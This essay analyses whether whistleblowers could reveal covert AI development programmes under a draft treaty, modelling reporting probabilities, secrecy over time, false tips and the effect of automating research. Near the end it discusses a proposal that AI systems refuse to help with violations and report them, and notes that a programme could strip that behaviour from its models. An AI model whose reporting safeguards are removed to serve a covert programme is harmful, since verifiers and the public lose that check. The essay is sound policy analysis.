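**Gravity.** Other things being equal, people are more likely to report serious wrongs than minor ones, and Scher and colleagues expect some insiders to fear superintelligence. However, managers can hire people who believe in the project, and a small chance of a catastrophe alarms some people far more than others. Staff may also think that a rival country is cheating and that their own has to keep up. The verifier could publish convincing evidence that the rival is keeping to the agreement, though a reporting channel can't change anyone's values. Rotblat left the Manhattan Project when he learned that Germany had abandoned its bomb programme.

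Auditors who felt their role required them to report wrongdoing were more likely to do so, but nobody in a covert programme has the job of exposing it. Scher suggests that world leaders should publicly declare that taking part in such a programme is a serious offence, even for people acting on orders. He cites a 1973 order in which the director of the CIA told all employees to report activities outside the agency's charter. A leader who had secretly approved a programme could make the same declaration, but staff could still cite it to justify reporting the programme.

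Regular visits by inspectors might do more than a hotline, because employees can ignore a hotline but would have to lie to hide a programme from an inspector who asked about it. In the laboratory, people were more likely to report wrongdoing when told to.

People who don't report wrongdoing are about as likely to be held back by the expectation that a report will achieve nothing as by fear. An international inspector is more likely than a programme's own managers to take a report seriously, but may not be able to act on it. Under the draft treaty, inspecting a suspected site requires the consensus of an executive council whose first members would be the United States and China. An accused member could block the inspection unless it had to abstain.

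A report could also bring a harsher response than the insider wants. The draft allows military strikes on AI hardware as a last resort, so an engineer who wants the programme to stop may still keep quiet if she thinks her report could get her colleagues killed.

When American states raised unemployment benefits, workers filed more safety complaints, which suggests that people report more when they have less to lose. But a witness in a covert programme risks losing her job, being charged with spying and going to prison. A state that is already breaking the agreement has little reason to obey the part that bans retaliation. The useful protections are therefore those that the verifier or other countries can provide, such as anonymity, money and asylum.

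Scher and colleagues cite two American precedents for giving defectors asylum. A 1949 law let in up to 100 defectors a year with their immediate families, and a 1992 law offered up to 750 visas to former Soviet scientists. Rewards would be harder to fund. The American programme for tips about financial fraud pays 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties collected, but a treaty violation may produce no fine to share, so the treaty's members would have to set up a fund in advance.

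According to Baker and colleagues, OpenAI listed 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model, Meta listed 529 for Llama 3, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini. These lists probably leave out builders, suppliers and many others who could notice a violation. But a covert programme might need far fewer researchers. Scher and colleagues quote the head of Amazon's AGI lab as saying he would trust fewer than 150 people with the computing budget for a leading model.

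The share of insiders who would report is the product of the shares who satisfy each premise in turn. Suppose that 80 per cent of insiders know enough, 20 per cent of those think the breach is grave, 50 per cent of those feel responsible, 30 per cent of those expect a report to work, and 25 per cent of those accept the risk. The share who report is then 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.25, or 0.6 per cent.

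### The chance of at least one report

A verifier may need only one good report, so even a 0.6 per cent chance of each insider reporting could be enough. If N insiders each report independently with probability p, the chance of at least one report is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With p = 0.6 per cent and N = 300, this is about 84 per cent.

The invented percentages above produce the same figure as a real survey. In 2010, 0.6 per cent of American federal employees who had witnessed wrongdoing told the news media, and at most 6.2 per cent told any of the outside bodies listed in the survey. The survey is only an illustration, because most of those witnesses had seen ordinary waste, had easier places to complain and did not risk prison for spying.

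| Each insider's chance of reporting | 30 insiders | 300 insiders |
|---|---|---|
| 6.2% | 85% | Over 99% |
| 0.6% | 16.5% | 84% |
| 0.06% | 2% | 16.5% |

Nuclear inspectors aim for about a 90 per cent chance of detecting a significant diversion of material, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025). Reaching 90 per cent through whistleblowers alone would take 383 insiders if each had a 0.6 per cent chance of reporting, and more than 3,800 if each had a 0.06 per cent chance.

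Modest changes to the premises can move a programme from one row of the table towards another. If asylum doubled the share of insiders who accept the risk, p would rise to 1.2 per cent and the chance of a report from 300 insiders would reach 97 per cent. If careful hiring instead cut the share who think the breach is grave from 20 to 2 per cent, the chance would fall to about 16 per cent.

The average also doesn't show how willingness to report varies among insiders. Suppose that two of the 300 insiders each have a 90 per cent chance of reporting and the others would never do it. The average is still 0.6 per cent, but the chance of at least one report is 99 per cent. That chance drops to zero if security staff identify and remove those two, so they can prevent a report without making everyone loyal.

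The formula's biggest weakness is its assumption that insiders decide independently. A single cause could silence all of them. For example, managers might convince everyone that the government has declared the programme, or the security service might watch every contact with inspectors. If there is an even chance that something like this silences everyone, the chance of a report falls from 84 per cent to 42 per cent. Adding staff then raises it very little, because even a million insiders would give only a 50 per cent chance of a report.

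### How long secrets last

A similar model, often quoted in arguments about conspiracy theories, also accounts for time. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, assumed that every conspirator has a small, constant chance of revealing the secret in each period, and that one leak is enough to expose the conspiracy. He estimated the parameters from three exposed scandals: the NSA's PRISM surveillance programme, misconduct at the FBI's crime laboratory, and the Tuskegee experiment, in which American health officials left Black men with syphilis essentially untreated. He concluded that conspiracies of 1,000 or more people quickly fail.

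In *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, Grimes restates the chance of exposure by time t, for a group of constant size, as 1 − exp(−t[1 − (1 − p)^N]), where N is the number of insiders and p is each insider's chance of talking per unit of time. If 300 insiders each have a 0.6 per cent chance of talking per year, the formula gives 57 per cent after one year and 98 per cent after five. The formula is flawed because its answer depends on the unit of time. Calculating the same risk by month instead of by year raises the first-year figure from 57 to 81 per cent.

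In Grimes's model, someone who has kept quiet for four years is no less likely to talk in the fifth. In the simpler model, each insider decides once, and the chance stays at 84 per cent however long the programme lasts. The truth is probably in between. People who have accepted keeping a secret rarely change their minds without a reason, but new staff arrive and others lose their jobs, as Vanunu and Mirzayanov did before their most damaging disclosures.

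The original paper also contained mathematical errors. In PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016), Richard Tol pointed out that statisticians had published models in 1972 for risks that change over time, and another comment called the numbers in the model "completely unsupportable". Grimes then issued a *Correction* (2016) to the equations for groups whose size changes, but kept his conclusions, which assumed a constant size.

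The choice of cases is a more serious problem. Hagen (2022) objects in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* that Grimes used only conspiracies that came to light, since nobody can count the ones that stayed secret. Leaving those out makes people seem more likely to talk than they are. Hagen also objects that Grimes counted whole institutions as conspirators. For a faked moon landing, Grimes used NASA's peak workforce of 411,000, although perhaps only a few hundred people would have needed to know.

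Leaving out undiscovered conspiracies makes Grimes's estimate of the leak rate too high, but counting too many conspirators in the three scandals makes it too low. If one leak came from 30,000 employees, but only 300 of them knew the secret, the true rate per person was 100 times the estimate. The two errors partly cancel, but nobody knows which is larger, so Grimes's estimate is no better than the 0.6 per cent figure as a guide to a covert AI programme.

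Hagen also cites the philosopher David Coady's argument that a conspiracy can succeed even if it later comes to light. This matters for AI because a programme that needs two years to build a dangerous system will have succeeded if the first report comes in the third year.

### What silence tells a verifier

If nobody reports anything, the verifier should become less suspicious, but how much less depends on how likely a report would have been if there were a programme. Suppose 200 of 1,000 countries are hiding a programme, so the verifier starts with a suspicion of 20 per cent for each country. If we assume for now that nobody makes false reports, no reports will come from the 800 honest countries.

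If each programme has an 84 per cent chance of producing a report, there will be no report from about 33 of the 200 cheating countries. That leaves 833 countries without a report, 33 of them cheating, so the verifier's suspicion of any one of them falls to about 4 per cent. If the chance of a report is only about 16 per cent, 167 cheating countries go unreported, and the suspicion falls only to about 17 per cent.

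| Chance that a programme produces a report | Suspicion after silence, starting from 20% |
|---|---|
| 84% | 4% |
| 42% (even chance of a shared cause of silence) | 13% |
| About 16% | 17% |

A verifier who gives the top and bottom rows equal weight should end up at about 11 per cent. More years of silence from the same people add little if most of them made up their minds early.

Reports of small violations could help the verifier judge whether silence about large ones is evidence of compliance. Suppose engineers in one country regularly report late paperwork and miscounted chips, while engineers in another have never reported anything. If nobody reports a secret data centre, that is much more reassuring in the first country, because people there evidently know about the reporting channel and dare to use it.

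### False reports

A report doesn't prove that a programme exists. Suppose that 10 per cent of honest countries produce a false report. A verifier that starts with the same 20 per cent suspicion and receives at least one report should raise it to 68 per cent if insiders are fairly likely to talk (the 84 per cent case), or to 29 per cent if they aren't (the 16 per cent case). If half of honest countries produce a false report, suspicion should rise to only 29 per cent even in the 84 per cent case.

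Mistaken tips sent in good faith could be common, because many people know a little about AI chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that the main AI hardware companies employ around a million people worldwide. If 200,000 of them work in one country and one in 1,000 sends in a mistaken tip each year, the verifier would get 200 mistaken tips a year from that country. The draft treaty allows at most 20 challenge inspections per country per year, so the verifier would have to discard most tips without visiting the site.

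Some false reports would be deliberate. A rival might send a fake whistleblower to get inspectors into a military base, and a cheating state might send several to make the channel look unreliable. AI also makes documents easier to forge. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article published by the CIA, predicts that AI will flood the world with disinformation and make human sources more important. In-person visits would help because an inspector can question a person about details that a forged file leaves out.

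Baker and colleagues suggest paying rewards only when the verifier can independently confirm the allegation. That makes sense for money, but a witness can't safely wait for confirmation before getting asylum, so it would be better to protect anyone who reasonably believes their allegation is true. The verifier could also ask for facts that are easy to check, such as a building's address and the number of chips inside.

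Too much caution also makes the verifier more likely to miss a programme. If it acts on only half of the true reports, the effective p falls from 0.6 to 0.3 per cent, and the chance of catching the programme of 300 falls from 84 to 59 per cent.

### When AI does the work

AI systems can do a growing share of the research that a covert programme would need. Scher expects them to do much, perhaps all, of it by the time any agreement takes effect. Most AI research today requires both experts and chips, but fully automated research would require only chips. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* makes the same point about weapons, which AI systems could develop without human workers who might blow the whistle.

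Cutting the programme from 300 people to 30 reduces the chance of a report from 84 to about 16 per cent. For that chance to return to 84 per cent, each of the 30 would need a 5.8 per cent chance of reporting, nearly ten times as high as before. The bystander research suggests that people in a smaller group may feel more responsible, but a tenfold increase in each person's chance of reporting seems unlikely. Managers can also choose and watch 30 people much more carefully than 300.

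Baker and colleagues raise the possibility of requiring AI systems that work as engineers to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A programme could remove this behaviour from its models, but the person who did so would be another potential witness. The protection would be weaker if the programme could start from a model that was never trained to behave this way.

Even a highly automated programme would need leaders to approve it, suppliers to deliver chips and power equipment, and technicians to build and repair the data centre. Many of these people would know less about AI than a researcher does, and would be less likely to recognise a violation. A verifier that expects automation should make its reporting channel known to electricians and chip dealers as well as AI researchers, and tell them exactly what an illegal site looks like.
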